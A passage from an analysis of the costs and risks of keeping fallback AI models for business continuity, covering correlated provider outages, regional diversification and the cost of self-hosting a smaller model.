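The calculation also assumes that the fallback will be available when the company needs it. If half of the events that remove the main model also remove the fallback, the weaker model in the example is worth only $32,000 a year.

Two American providers could easily fall under one government's order. In late June 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their newest models because of the US government, a French company with accounts at both could use only the older models. Two providers can also fail at the same time for ordinary reasons, such as relying on the same cloud company.

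Forrester warns that replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one only exchanges one government's control for another's. That is a good objection to relying on the foreign model alone, but a company that keeps both loses service only if both become unavailable at once. Forrester also recommends looking for backup providers in other regions.

A self-hosted model avoids most of these problems but can cost more than the protection is worth. If a large model needs eight chips and each costs $2 an hour to rent, keeping them ready all year costs about $140,000. Renting them only for an 18-day emergency would cost about $7,000, but other companies might be trying to rent the same chips.

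A smaller model costs less. Qwen3-32B takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it can fit on one large data-centre chip, which would cost about $17,500 a year at the same price per chip. Somebody also has to install security patches, even while the model is idle, because attackers could exploit an unpatched server. If a quarter of an engineer's time costs $40,000, the total is $57,500, just below the $64,000 that the weaker fallback was worth.

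One chip might not handle all of the company's usual requests. A bank could reserve the chip for checking payments, where even a short interruption is expensive, and have employees write their own emails until the main model is available again.
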